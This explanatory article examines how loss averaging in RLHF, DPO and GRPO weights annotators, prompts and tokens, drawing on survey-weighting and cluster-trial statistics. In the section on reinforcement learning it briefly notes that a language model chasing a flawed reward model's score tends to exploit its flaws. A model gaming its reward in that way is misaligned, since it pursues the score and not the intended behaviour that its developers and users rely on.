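# How loss weighting in AI alignment decides whose preferences count

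## How human preferences become a training loss

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to answer in ways people approve of, which is a large part of what researchers call AI alignment. Much of the evidence about what people approve of comes from annotators, who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The training algorithm works on a single number, the loss, which is lower when the model fits the annotators' judgements better. Combining many thousands of judgements into one number takes some kind of average, and there is more than one way to average. If every judgement has the same weight, the annotators who made the most judgements have the most influence on the loss.

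The loss reduction is the rule that combines many small losses into the one that training minimises. Any such rule gives each word, answer, question and annotator an implicit weight, or share of the total loss. Developers often choose the rule in one line of code. Pollsters have a century of theory about the same problem, which arises when they interview some groups at higher rates than others.

### From comparisons to a reward

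The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the language model on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), established this recipe as the standard.

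The second step uses comparisons, each of which is one annotator's judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. The example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second response. Many comparisons have no right answer of this kind, and the preferred response only has to be better than the alternative shown. Some interfaces let annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert reports that developers usually keep only the direction, so strong and weak preferences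 are recorded identically.

To turn these choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

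A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding 100 to every reward would change nothing, so the absolute level of a reward carries no information. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss $\ell$ for that comparison is 0.13. If it scores the rejected response 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. In practice the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, and training lowers the average of $\ell$ over all $n$ comparisons. Liu and colleagues write that average with a factor of $1/n$, and Lambert's sample code calls a mean function. Both are easy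 to overlook, but they reflect a decision to weight every comparison equally.

A small example shows what it decides. Ana, Ben and Cho compare detailed answers with concise ones, and suppose for simplicity that nothing else about the answers matters. Ana supplies 80 comparisons, Ben 15 and Cho 5. Ana prefers the detailed answer 90% of the time, Ben and Cho only 30% of the time. The expected number of wins for detail is 72 from Ana, 4.5 from Ben and 1.5 from Cho, or 78 in 100. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap in favour of detail. The average loss is then

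$$L(\Delta) = -0.78 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.22 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

and its slope, $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.78$, is zero when the predicted probability matches the observed share. That happens at $\Delta = \log(0.78/0.22)$, about 1.27. The reward model has a clear lean towards detail, although two of the three people prefer concise answers.

### From the reward to the language model

In the third step the language model generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Reward models have flaws, and a language model that chases the score without restraint tends to find them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after the first step. With $\pi$ for the language model in training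 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' output probabilities lie apart and $\beta$ sets the price of distance. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

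For Ben and Cho, the reward gap of 1.27 multiplies the odds of a detailed answer at the optimum by about 3.5 when $\beta = 1$ and by more than 300,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, but a modest lead in the pooled comparisons can still become near-uniform behaviour in the finished model. The choice of average can therefore matter more than the difference between 78% and some other figure would suggest.

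Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Its starting point is the same exact solution, read backwards. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss on one comparison:

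$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by raising the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected response's. The basic version again takes a plain mean over comparisons, so the weighting question remains without a reward model, and Ana's 80 comparisons count for as much as they did with one.

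### The levels at which one can average

Preference data come in layers, and a developer can equalise shares at any of them.

| Level | One item | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or piece of a word | – |
| Response | One complete answer | Its tokens |
| Comparison | One annotator's judgement | Two responses |
| Prompt | One question or instruction | All responses to it and all comparisons between them |
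| Annotator | One person who judges | All of that person's comparisons |
| Target population | The people whose preferences the training should represent | The annotators, if they come from it, and everyone nobody asked |

One annotator judges many prompts, and one prompt can go to several annotators, so giving each prompt an equal share of the loss does not give each annotator an equal share.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, because ranking is a fast way to collect comparisons. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so a plain mean over comparisons would have given a prompt with nine responses six times the weight of a prompt with four. The team instead kept all comparisons from one prompt together and divided their loss by the number of pairs. They did this because the reward model overfitted after a single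 pass when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset. Lambert points out that it also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating. The team also capped the number of prompts at 200 per user ID, which limits each customer's share of the questions that annotators judged.

### Weights as a way of drawing a sample

All of these choices have a common form. Let $\ell_c$ be the loss on comparison $c$, let $w_c$ be its weight, which must not be negative, and let $W$ be the sum of all the weights. Then

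$$\sum_c w_c\, \ell_c \;=\; W \sum_c \frac{w_c}{W}\, \ell_c \;=\; W \cdot \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\big[\ell_c\big], \qquad q_c = \frac{w_c}{W}$$

The fractions $w_c/W$ are non-negative and sum to one, so they are probabilities. The weighted loss is $W$ times the expected loss when comparison $c$ is drawn with probability $w_c/W$. If the weights sum to one, as they do in any average, the two losses are equal. Otherwise, $W$ rescales the loss without moving its minimum, though it changes the balance between the loss and any separate penalty in the objective. The gradient, which determines the direction in which training moves the parameters, is also $W$ times its expected value, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

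Choosing a reduction rule is therefore equivalent to choosing how often to sample each comparison. Doubling a comparison's weight has the same expected effect as adding a second copy of it to the dataset. Taking the plain mean over the 100 comparisons is equivalent to sampling them uniformly, which selects one of Ana's 80 comparisons 80% of the time.

This equivalence has long been known in optimisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm* (Needell, Srebro and Ward, 2013) states it for data that already arrive unevenly. If item $i$ appears with probability $p(i)$ and gets weight $w(i)$, its effective probability is proportional to $w(i)\,p(i)$. In preference data, loss weights therefore multiply the frequencies that recruitment and workload have already set, and equal weights leave any unevenness unchanged. Conversely, a trainer can draw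 some items more often and divide their losses by the same factor, which recovers the original objective.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved a version of this equivalence for reinforcement learning agents that replay past experience and favour the moments they predicted worst. On a standard benchmark, they replaced the uneven sampling with uniform sampling and a suitably altered loss, and performance did not suffer. Their agents controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, so the experiment did not test language models directly, but the algebra does not depend on the kind of data.

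*Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) proves that uniform sampling and importance sampling, which draws some examples more often and uses weights to correct for this, have the same expected gradient, though the variance can differ. Two training designs with the same expected gradient can therefore behave differently in a finite run.

### Where the equivalence stops

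The argument covers weights that stand outside the per-example loss. It does not cover changes inside it. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, used a reward loss with a margin $m$ that grew with the strength of the annotator's preference:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big)$$

A margin's effect depends on the current reward gap, so no fixed extra weight on strong preferences can reproduce it. With a margin of 3, the loss pushes the rewards apart 1.9 times as hard as the ordinary loss when the gap is 0, and more than 10 times as hard when the gap is 3. Fujimoto and colleagues show how to express one loss as another with uneven sampling, under certain conditions, but the sampling probabilities depend on the model's current state and change as it learns, unlike a sampling design written down before training. The $\beta$ in DPO is also inside the loss,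 so the same caution applies to treating it as a weight.

Comparisons with equal weights in the loss can still have unequal effects on the parameters. In DPO, each comparison's gradient includes a factor between 0 and 1 that is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks the pair correctly. If the implicit rewards differ by 2, the factor is 0.88 for an incorrect ranking and 0.12 for a correct one. As training continues, the comparisons that affect the parameters most are those the model still ranks incorrectly, whoever made them.

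The other limit is that the weights can be negative. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which multiply the gradient of a response's log-probability by its advantage, meaning how much better or worse the response scored than some baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the baseline is the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. If a group consists of a detailed response with a reward of 1.27 and a concise one with a reward of 0, their advantages before any further scaling are about +0.63 and −0.63, so training makes the detailed response more likely and the concise one less likely. These advantages cannot be sampling weights, because one is negative and they sum to zero, which makes it impossible to normalize them by dividing by their sum.

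Fujimoto and colleagues meet the same obstacle, since their conversion from one loss to another requires non-negative priorities and gradients that point the same way. Leaving the sign inside the term and treating only the non-negative factor in front as a weight avoids the problem. A factor such as one over the response length can then still act as a sampling probability. But more weight no longer always favours a response, because giving a larger share to one with a negative advantage makes training push harder against it.

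### Whose preference the 0.78 describes

Fitting each annotator's choices separately would give a reward gap of 2.20 in favour of detail for Ana, and 0.85 in favour of concision for both Ben and Cho. The pooled gap of 1.27 describes none of them. In their survey, Liu and colleagues trace this to the basic Bradley-Terry model's assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism. If they do share one, it hardly matters how many comparisons each person supplied. Otherwise, those numbers affect the result, and Liu and colleagues warn that the policy may then fit the intended population poorly.

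Real annotators depart from the assumption to varying degrees. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, and any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. This small drop suggests that the exact mix of contractors did not matter much within this group. It is weak evidence about anyone else, because OpenAI had picked these contractors with a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

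Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. To answer for those choices, the organisation first has to say what it wants to estimate. Liu and colleagues list as candidates an average over people, a figure for each subgroup, a personal reward for each user and some robust compromise, and they treat the choice among them as open. Weights can serve several of these aims, but they do not by themselves determine how a divided group's preferences become one behaviour. Taking a plain mean over comparisons also chooses a target, namely the preferences of a population that is 80% Ana.

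## What survey statistics says about weights and clusters

On average, 78 of the 100 comparisons by Ana, Ben and Cho favour the detailed answer. The 78% is correct as an average over comparisons but far too high as an average over people, because the three people's rates of preferring detail average (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3, or 50%. Statisticians call the quantity to be estimated the estimand, the method of calculation the estimator, and the resulting number the estimate. Bias is the gap between the estimand and the average estimate over all the samples that the same procedure could have drawn. The same estimator can be unbiased for one estimand and badly biased for another, so nobody can say whether 78% is biased until the estimand is named.

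*What Are We Weighting For?* (Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, 2013) gives an example in which the right answer is known. The official US poverty rate for 1967 was 13%. In the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey, 26% of the sample was poor, because the survey had deliberately recruited extra low-income households to learn more about them. Weighting each household in inverse proportion to its chance of selection brings the estimate to 12%.

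### Dividing by the chance of inclusion

The idea behind this correction dates from the 1940s, and Horvitz and Thompson gave it its standard form in 1952. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, sets it out in modern notation. A population has $N$ people, and person $i$ has a value $y_i$, say 1 for preferring detailed answers and 0 otherwise. The estimand is the population mean $\mu$. The sampling design gives person $i$ an inclusion probability $\pi_i$, and $S_i$ equals 1 if that person ends up in the sample and 0 if not. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each observed value by its inclusion probability:

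$$\hat\mu_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{S_i\, y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Someone with a 1 in 20 chance of inclusion counts as 20 people. The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes two lines, because the average value of $S_i$ is $\pi_i$:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu_{\text{HT}}\big] &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbb{E}[S_i]\, y_i}{\pi_i} \\ &= \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i\, y_i}{\pi_i} = \mu\end{aligned}$$

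The proof assumes nothing about what people think or how their opinions vary, but it requires every $\pi_i$ to be known and greater than zero. If some people have no chance of entering the sample, weighting the others cannot make up for their absence.

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents. Of these, 200 use a chatbot every day, and 90% of them prefer detailed answers. The other 800 use it occasionally, and 30% of them prefer detailed answers, so the true share for the town is 42%. A survey reaches each daily user with probability 0.5 and each occasional user with probability 0.05. A typical sample has 100 daily users, 90 of whom prefer detail, and 40 occasional users, 12 of whom do. The unweighted share is 102/140, or 73%. Weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of being reached, 2 for daily users and 20 for occasional users, gives (180 + 240)/1,000, or 42%.

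The method has a well-known weakness, which is that its estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. If chance brings in 50 occasional users instead of 40, the weights add up to 1,200 people in a town of 1,000. Were everyone in town to prefer detailed answers, the estimate would be 120%. The usual remedy, the Hájek estimator, divides by the sum of the weights that actually occurred:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{H}} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\, y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i S_i/\pi_i}$$

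The Hájek estimate always stays within the range of the data, and it works without knowing $N$. It has a small bias because its denominator is also random. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. In the town, the bias is about 0.2 percentage points, while the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 6.9 points to 5.9 if residents enter the sample independently. Training code that divides a weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights computes a Hájek estimate, but a single batch may contain too few items for the bias to be negligible.

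Ignoring the weights causes a different sort of error. Miratrix and colleagues derive it for the effects of treatments, and the same algebra applies to a simple mean. With $\bar\pi$ for the average inclusion probability, the unweighted mean has a bias of approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\bar\pi},\, y_i\right)$$

where the covariance runs over the whole population. In the town this comes to 0.31, the distance between 42% and 73%, and a larger sample would not reduce it. The bias disappears if everyone has the same chance of inclusion, or if people's chances are uncorrelated with their opinions.

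The same method works when $y_i$ is not an opinion but the loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ that a model with parameters $\theta$ incurs on item $i$. Dividing each sampled loss by its inclusion probability then gives an unbiased estimate of the population's average loss for every $\theta$. The parameters that minimise the weighted sample loss are not exactly unbiased, but Solon and colleagues explain that they are consistent, meaning that they approach the population's minimiser as the sample grows. This holds for sums of squares, for negative log-likelihoods such as the Bradley-Terry loss, and for many other criteria.

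### Samples drawn in stages

Many surveys choose groups first and then people within them. Statisticians call the groups clusters, and the chances multiply. If cluster $i$ enters with probability $\pi_i$ and person $j$ then enters with probability $\pi_{j \mid i}$, that person's overall inclusion probability is

$$\pi_{ij} = \pi_i \times \pi_{j \mid i}$$

A common kind of telephone poll selects households at random and then one adult in each. An adult in a household with three adults has a third of the chance of being selected that an adult living alone has, and so needs a weight of 3. Gelman (2007), in *Rejoinder*, compares these theoretical weights with the weights needed to make three US election polls from 1988 match the census. For households with three adults, the two CBS polls needed weights of only 1.35 and 1.53, relative to people living alone. The National Election Survey, which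 tried harder to reach everyone it had selected, needed 2.30. Pollsters are more likely to find somebody at home where more adults live, which partly offsets each adult's lower chance of selection. The probabilities in the formula are therefore the chances of ending up in the data, which can differ from the chances in the sampling plan. The error did little harm in these polls because household size had almost no correlation with how people voted.

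A factor can also enter the weights for reasons unrelated to sampling. Suppose school $i$ enters a study with probability $\pi_i$, and $m_i$ of its $M_i$ pupils, picked at random, answer a question. Each pupil's inclusion probability is $\pi_i m_i / M_i$, so a researcher who wants the mean over all pupils gives each answer the weight $M_i/(\pi_i m_i)$. A researcher who wants every school to count equally uses $1/(\pi_i m_i)$ instead. Both weights correct for how the sample was drawn, and they differ only in the factor $M_i$, which makes a school with 1,000 pupils count ten times as much as a school with 100.

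### When large clusters differ from small ones

Medical researchers now debate which of these two averages to use in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, illustrate the choice with a fictional trial. The treatment raises outcomes by 5 points in three small clusters of 10 participants each, and by 1 point in three large clusters of 100 participants each. The average effect is 1.4 points over participants and 3 points over clusters.

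The individual average gives every person the same weight. The cluster average gives every cluster the same weight, which an analyst can achieve by weighting each person by $1/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the size of that person's cluster, or by taking a mean within each cluster and then a plain mean of those means. With $\theta_i$ for the average outcome or effect in cluster $i$, $K$ for the number of clusters and $\bar n$ for their average size, the gap between the two is

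$$\frac{\sum_i n_i\theta_i}{\sum_i n_i} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \theta_i = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{n_i}{\bar n},\, \theta_i\right)$$

This is the same bias formula as for unweighted surveys, with cluster size in place of the inclusion probability. The two averages are equal when the covariance is zero, which happens if all clusters are the same size, if they all have the same $\theta_i$, or if size and $\theta_i$ vary but are uncorrelated. In the fictional trial, the covariance is −1.64, so the individual average is 1.36 while the cluster average is 3. In the opening example, where the annotators are the clusters, the covariance is 0.28, which is the gap between 50% and 78%.

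Cluster size is called informative when it is related to what happens in the cluster. Kahan and colleagues note that large hospitals may have more experienced staff than small ones, and large urban schools may have poorer pupils than small rural ones. The relationship can also be a by-product of the study, as when well-run clinics both treat patients better and recruit more of them. For a difference in means between treatments, informative cluster size matters only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. For an odds ratio, the two averages can differ even if the treatment works equally well everywhere, as long as large and small clusters start from different levels.

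The appropriate average depends on the question. Kahan and colleagues discuss a programme to improve emergency abdominal surgery in hospitals. For its main outcome, death within 90 days, they recommend the individual average because the aim is to find out how many lives the programme saves. A secondary outcome, whether a senior surgeon was in the operating theatre, measures whether hospitals changed their practice, so the cluster average may be more relevant.

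### How much it matters in a real trial

Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023) knew of no earlier study that had formally looked for informative cluster size in a cluster-randomised trial, so in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* they reanalysed a trial called TRIGGER. It had compared restrictive and liberal blood transfusion policies in patients with acute bleeding from the upper gut. Six hospitals took part, with 91 to 201 patients each. The researchers estimated the effect on 17 outcomes using both kinds of average and the models that trial statisticians often use.

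| Outcome | Individual average | Cluster average | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital (difference) | −1.35 | −1.33 | −1.35 |
| Self-rated health, visual scale (difference) | 4.15 | 2.84 | 3.23 |
| Death in hospital (odds ratio) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Further bleeding in hospital (odds ratio) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Clots or loss of blood supply, in hospital (odds ratio) | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

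The choice made little difference for most of the 17 outcomes, but for 5 of them the two averages differed by more than 10%. The biggest gap was in self-rated health, where the cluster average was 32% smaller than the individual average.

Chance could explain some of this. The confidence interval for the individual average in self-rated health runs from −3.37 to 11.66, so the trial did not establish that the policy had an effect. In simulations without informative cluster size, a gap as large as the one in self-rated health turned up 19% of the time. But gaps above 10% in five or more outcomes turned up only 4.8% of the time, and all five observed gaps went in the same direction. Missing data could also explain the gaps in self-rated health and the other quality-of-life outcome, because 46% of patients had no recorded answer. The trial makes informative cluster size plausible in practice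 but does not show how common it is. The hospitals were fairly similar in size, with just over twice as many patients in the largest as in the smallest. When size is informative, greater variation in size generally widens the gap.

### Standard models can miss both averages

In the row for self-rated health, the estimate from the standard mixed-effects model lies between the two averages. This model gives each cluster its own random shift up or down. For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers used generalised estimating equations with an exchangeable correlation, which assumes that any two members of a cluster are equally similar. Both methods weight the data for precision, and the resulting weights match neither estimand.

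The reason lies in how precisely one can measure a cluster's mean. Suppose outcomes have a component with variance $\sigma_c^2$ that everyone in a cluster shares, and an individual component with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The mean of cluster $i$ then has variance $\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2/n_i$. More people reduce the individual part but leave the shared part as it was. Weighting each cluster by one over this variance gives

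$$w_i \propto \frac{n_i}{1 + (n_i - 1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. When $\rho$ is 0, the weight is $n_i$ and the result is the individual average. When $\rho$ is 1, every cluster has the same weight and the result is the cluster average. Anything between the extremes produces a mixture. In the fictional trial with clusters of 10 and 100, a $\rho$ of 0.05 gives each large cluster 2.4 times the weight of a small one, where the individual average would give it 10 times the weight. The average effect under these weights is 2.16, which is neither 1.36 nor 3. Adding more clusters of the same kinds would not bring it closer to either.

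If every cluster has the same treatment effect, all of these weights give the same difference in means on average, and the mixed model's estimate has the least noise. Some investigators may therefore accept a little bias in exchange for a smaller trial. Kahan and colleagues object that both the gain in precision and the potential bias depend on $\rho$, so the trials that would gain the most precision may also have the largest bias. They prefer to let the estimand determine the weights, calculate the estimate as though all observations were independent, and account for the similarity within clusters only when calculating the margin of error.

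### Stating the weights in advance

Kahan and colleagues argued in 2022 that investigators should choose between the averages while designing a trial and record the choice in its protocol. Otherwise a technical decision, such as switching methods because there are few clusters, can change the question being studied without anyone noticing.

Formal guidance followed in May 2026, when *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026) extended an international standard for clinical trials. Under that standard, investigators should describe five attributes of what they want to estimate: the population, the treatments, the outcome, the handling of events such as patients abandoning treatment, and the summary measure. The group reviewed the literature, surveyed 73 participants over three rounds and held a consensus meeting with 22 people, then kept the five attributes and expanded three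 of them. Investigators should now state which clusters, as well as which individuals, belong to the population. The summary measure should include how individuals and clusters are weighted, which makes the weights part of the research question rather than a detail of the analysis. The framework does not recommend one weighting over another. Among its worked examples, a trial of ultraviolet disinfection in hospital rooms uses the cluster average, and a trial of menstrual health support in schools uses the individual average.

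The framework also distinguishes marginal summaries, which pool people before calculating the effect, from cluster-specific summaries, which calculate the effect within each cluster before averaging. One of its examples has two clusters of 100 people each. Treatment raises the share with an outcome from 50% to 90% in one cluster and from 10% to 50% in the other, so the odds ratio is 9 in each. When the people are pooled first, the share rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is 5.4. Both numbers are correct, and weighting doesn't explain the difference because the clusters are equally large.

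Reward gaps raise the same issue, because a gap in the Bradley-Terry model is a log-odds. If Ana, Ben and Cho have equal weight, averaging their rates of preferring detail gives 50%, which corresponds to a gap of 0, but averaging their individual gaps gives 0.17. "Each person counts equally" therefore defines an estimand only if one also specifies what is being averaged.

### Whether to weight at all

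Some statisticians prefer not to weight the data. Little (2007), in *Comment*, traces the disagreement to two views of where chance enters a survey. In the design-based view, people's answers are fixed and only who gets into the sample is random, so inclusion probabilities are central, as in the Horvitz-Thompson proof. In the model-based view, the task is to use the sampled people's answers to predict everyone else's, which depends on a good model of the answers.

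In 1971 the statistician Debabrata Basu published a story, which Little calls an extreme parody, that shows what can go wrong with weights alone. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, an average one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, but gives Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the others a 1 in 4,900 chance. The draw selects Sambo, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the whole herd is his weight divided by 0.99, or roughly the weight of one elephant. The estimator is unbiased over all possible draws, but this estimate is far too low. According to Little, the method predicts well when the measured values are roughly proportional to the inclusion probabilities, and can do badly when they are not.

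Much of the practical dispute depends on whether the model is right. Suppose, as Solon and colleagues do, that a regression correctly describes how the average outcome depends on the explanatory variables, and that people's chances of inclusion depend only on those variables. The weighted and unweighted estimates then both approach the true coefficients, and the weights affect only precision, which they can easily reduce. Economists studying whether easier divorce laws raised divorce rates had weighted each US state by its population, one of them on the grounds that large states provide more precise data. Solon and colleagues found that the standard errors for the first eight years after a change in the law were only about half as large without the weights. People in one state share local influences, so by the variance formula above, California's divorce rate is hardly more informative than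 Wyoming's.

The condition about inclusion is essential. If researchers study how people choose to commute by interviewing bus passengers at the station and drivers in the car park, the chance of inclusion depends on the choice they want to explain, so even a correct model generally needs weights.

Weights also change the answer when effects differ between people or places and the model doesn't account for this. In an earlier version of the divorce analysis, which used the divorce rate instead of its logarithm, the weighted and unweighted estimates differed dramatically. Leaving out California brought them closer together. The estimates may have differed because the laws had a different effect in large states and the two regressions averaged these unequal effects in different proportions. Solon and colleagues therefore advise reporting both versions, since a large gap is a warning that the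 model leaves something out.

Weighting a regression by population does not always recover the population average. Suppose an effect is 1 in the countryside and 3 in cities, and half the population lives in each, so the true average is 2. A regression that assumes a single effect depends more on places where the explanatory variable varies more. If the variance is four times as high in cities, the weighted regression puts 80% of its emphasis there and estimates 2.6. The right weights guarantee the right average only in simple cases, such as a comparison of group means. The example with Ana, Ben and Cho is one of these cases because its model fits a single number. A reward model that learns how much people value length from answers of many different lengths is not, so equal shares of the loss may not give people equal influence on what it learns.

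Gelman's *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) opens with the sentence "Survey weighting is a mess." One reason is that real weights are rarely the inverse selection probabilities that theory assumes. Seven CBS polls in the week before the 1988 US election had identical designs, yet the weight for men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27, because each sample happened to contain a different mix of respondents and the pollsters adjusted the weights to compensate. Gelman would rather fit a regression on everything that affects inclusion in the sample, then average its predictions over the population. But this approach has problems too. In a survey of New Yorkers, the share of adults in good health rose by 3.4 percentage points between 1999 and 2001 according to weighted averages, but by 6.6 points according to a regression that controlled for the same variables.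 Gelman found the weighted averages more believable here, and Roderick Little suspected that the two figures measured slightly different things.

Lohr (2007), in *Comment*, denies that weighting is a mess and thinks that people ask too much of it. Weights only add noise if all groups have the same average, but they often reduce bias if the averages differ, especially when some groups respond less than others. Lohr also values having a single set of weights, built without looking at the answers, because it produces figures that add up across a whole report and that a statistician can defend to politicians who want a particular result. Models tend to lack this property. In his rejoinder, Gelman concedes that both approaches can work reasonably well, but he is puzzled about what a weighted logistic regression likelihood is supposed to represent. This matters here because the Bradley-Terry loss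 has that form. The design-based answer is that it estimates the loss over the entire population, which is well defined.

How often weighting matters depends on the sample. Miratrix and colleagues examined survey experiments run through the polling firm YouGov and found that weighting did not substantially change the average effects but considerably reduced statistical power. Those samples were already broadly representative. Weighting cut the estimate by more than half in the poverty survey, whose sample was unrepresentative.

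Little and Gelman prefer models, but they still have to choose a population. Their method predicts an average for each group and only then combines the averages according to each group's share of the population. A model with a separate reward gap for each of Ana, Ben and Cho could fit all 100 comparisons without any weights, but a developer who needs a single gap would still have to decide how much each person should count.

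## Tokens, responses and prompts in reinforcement learning

By the time reinforcement learning starts, the reward model already reflects a choice about how much each annotator counts. The gap of 1.27 in favour of detail is a single number, and no average over tokens or responses can separate Ana's contribution from Ben's and Cho's. Reinforcement learning also averages its own loss over a batch of prompts, several sampled responses to each prompt, and the tokens in those responses. The loss reduction determines how much weight each prompt, response and token gets.

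Almost all the experiments on these averages use mathematics and code. In this setup, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response and returns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This reward does not depend on anyone's preferences. The algebra of the weights holds for any reward, but the measured effects on accuracy and length may differ when the reward comes from people.

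### The GRPO objective and its divisors

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 to train models in mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16. Response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. All tokens in a response share this advantage. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the model now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the response. Leaving out the penalty for straying from the reference model, training maximises

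$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{\phi_{i,t}}{G\,T_i}\right]$$

$$\phi_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

The clip function limits the ratio to a range around 1, typically 0.8 to 1.2, so that one batch cannot move the model too far. Right after sampling, every ratio is 1, and each token contributes its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability.

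This is a sequence mean, because the factor $1/T_i$ averages the terms within each response before they are averaged across responses. DAPO, a popular variant from 2025, instead sums the terms of all tokens in a group and divides by the group's token count. Averaging the results over prompts gives a prompt mean. A trainer can also pool the tokens of the whole batch and take one token mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, replace $T_i$ with a constant, such as the maximum response length, and drop the division by the standard deviation. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

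The names vary between papers. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "token aggregation" for pooling the tokens of one group. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) calls the same calculation a "prompt average" and reserves "token average" for pooling the tokens of the whole batch. The two kinds of pooling give identical shares within a single group.

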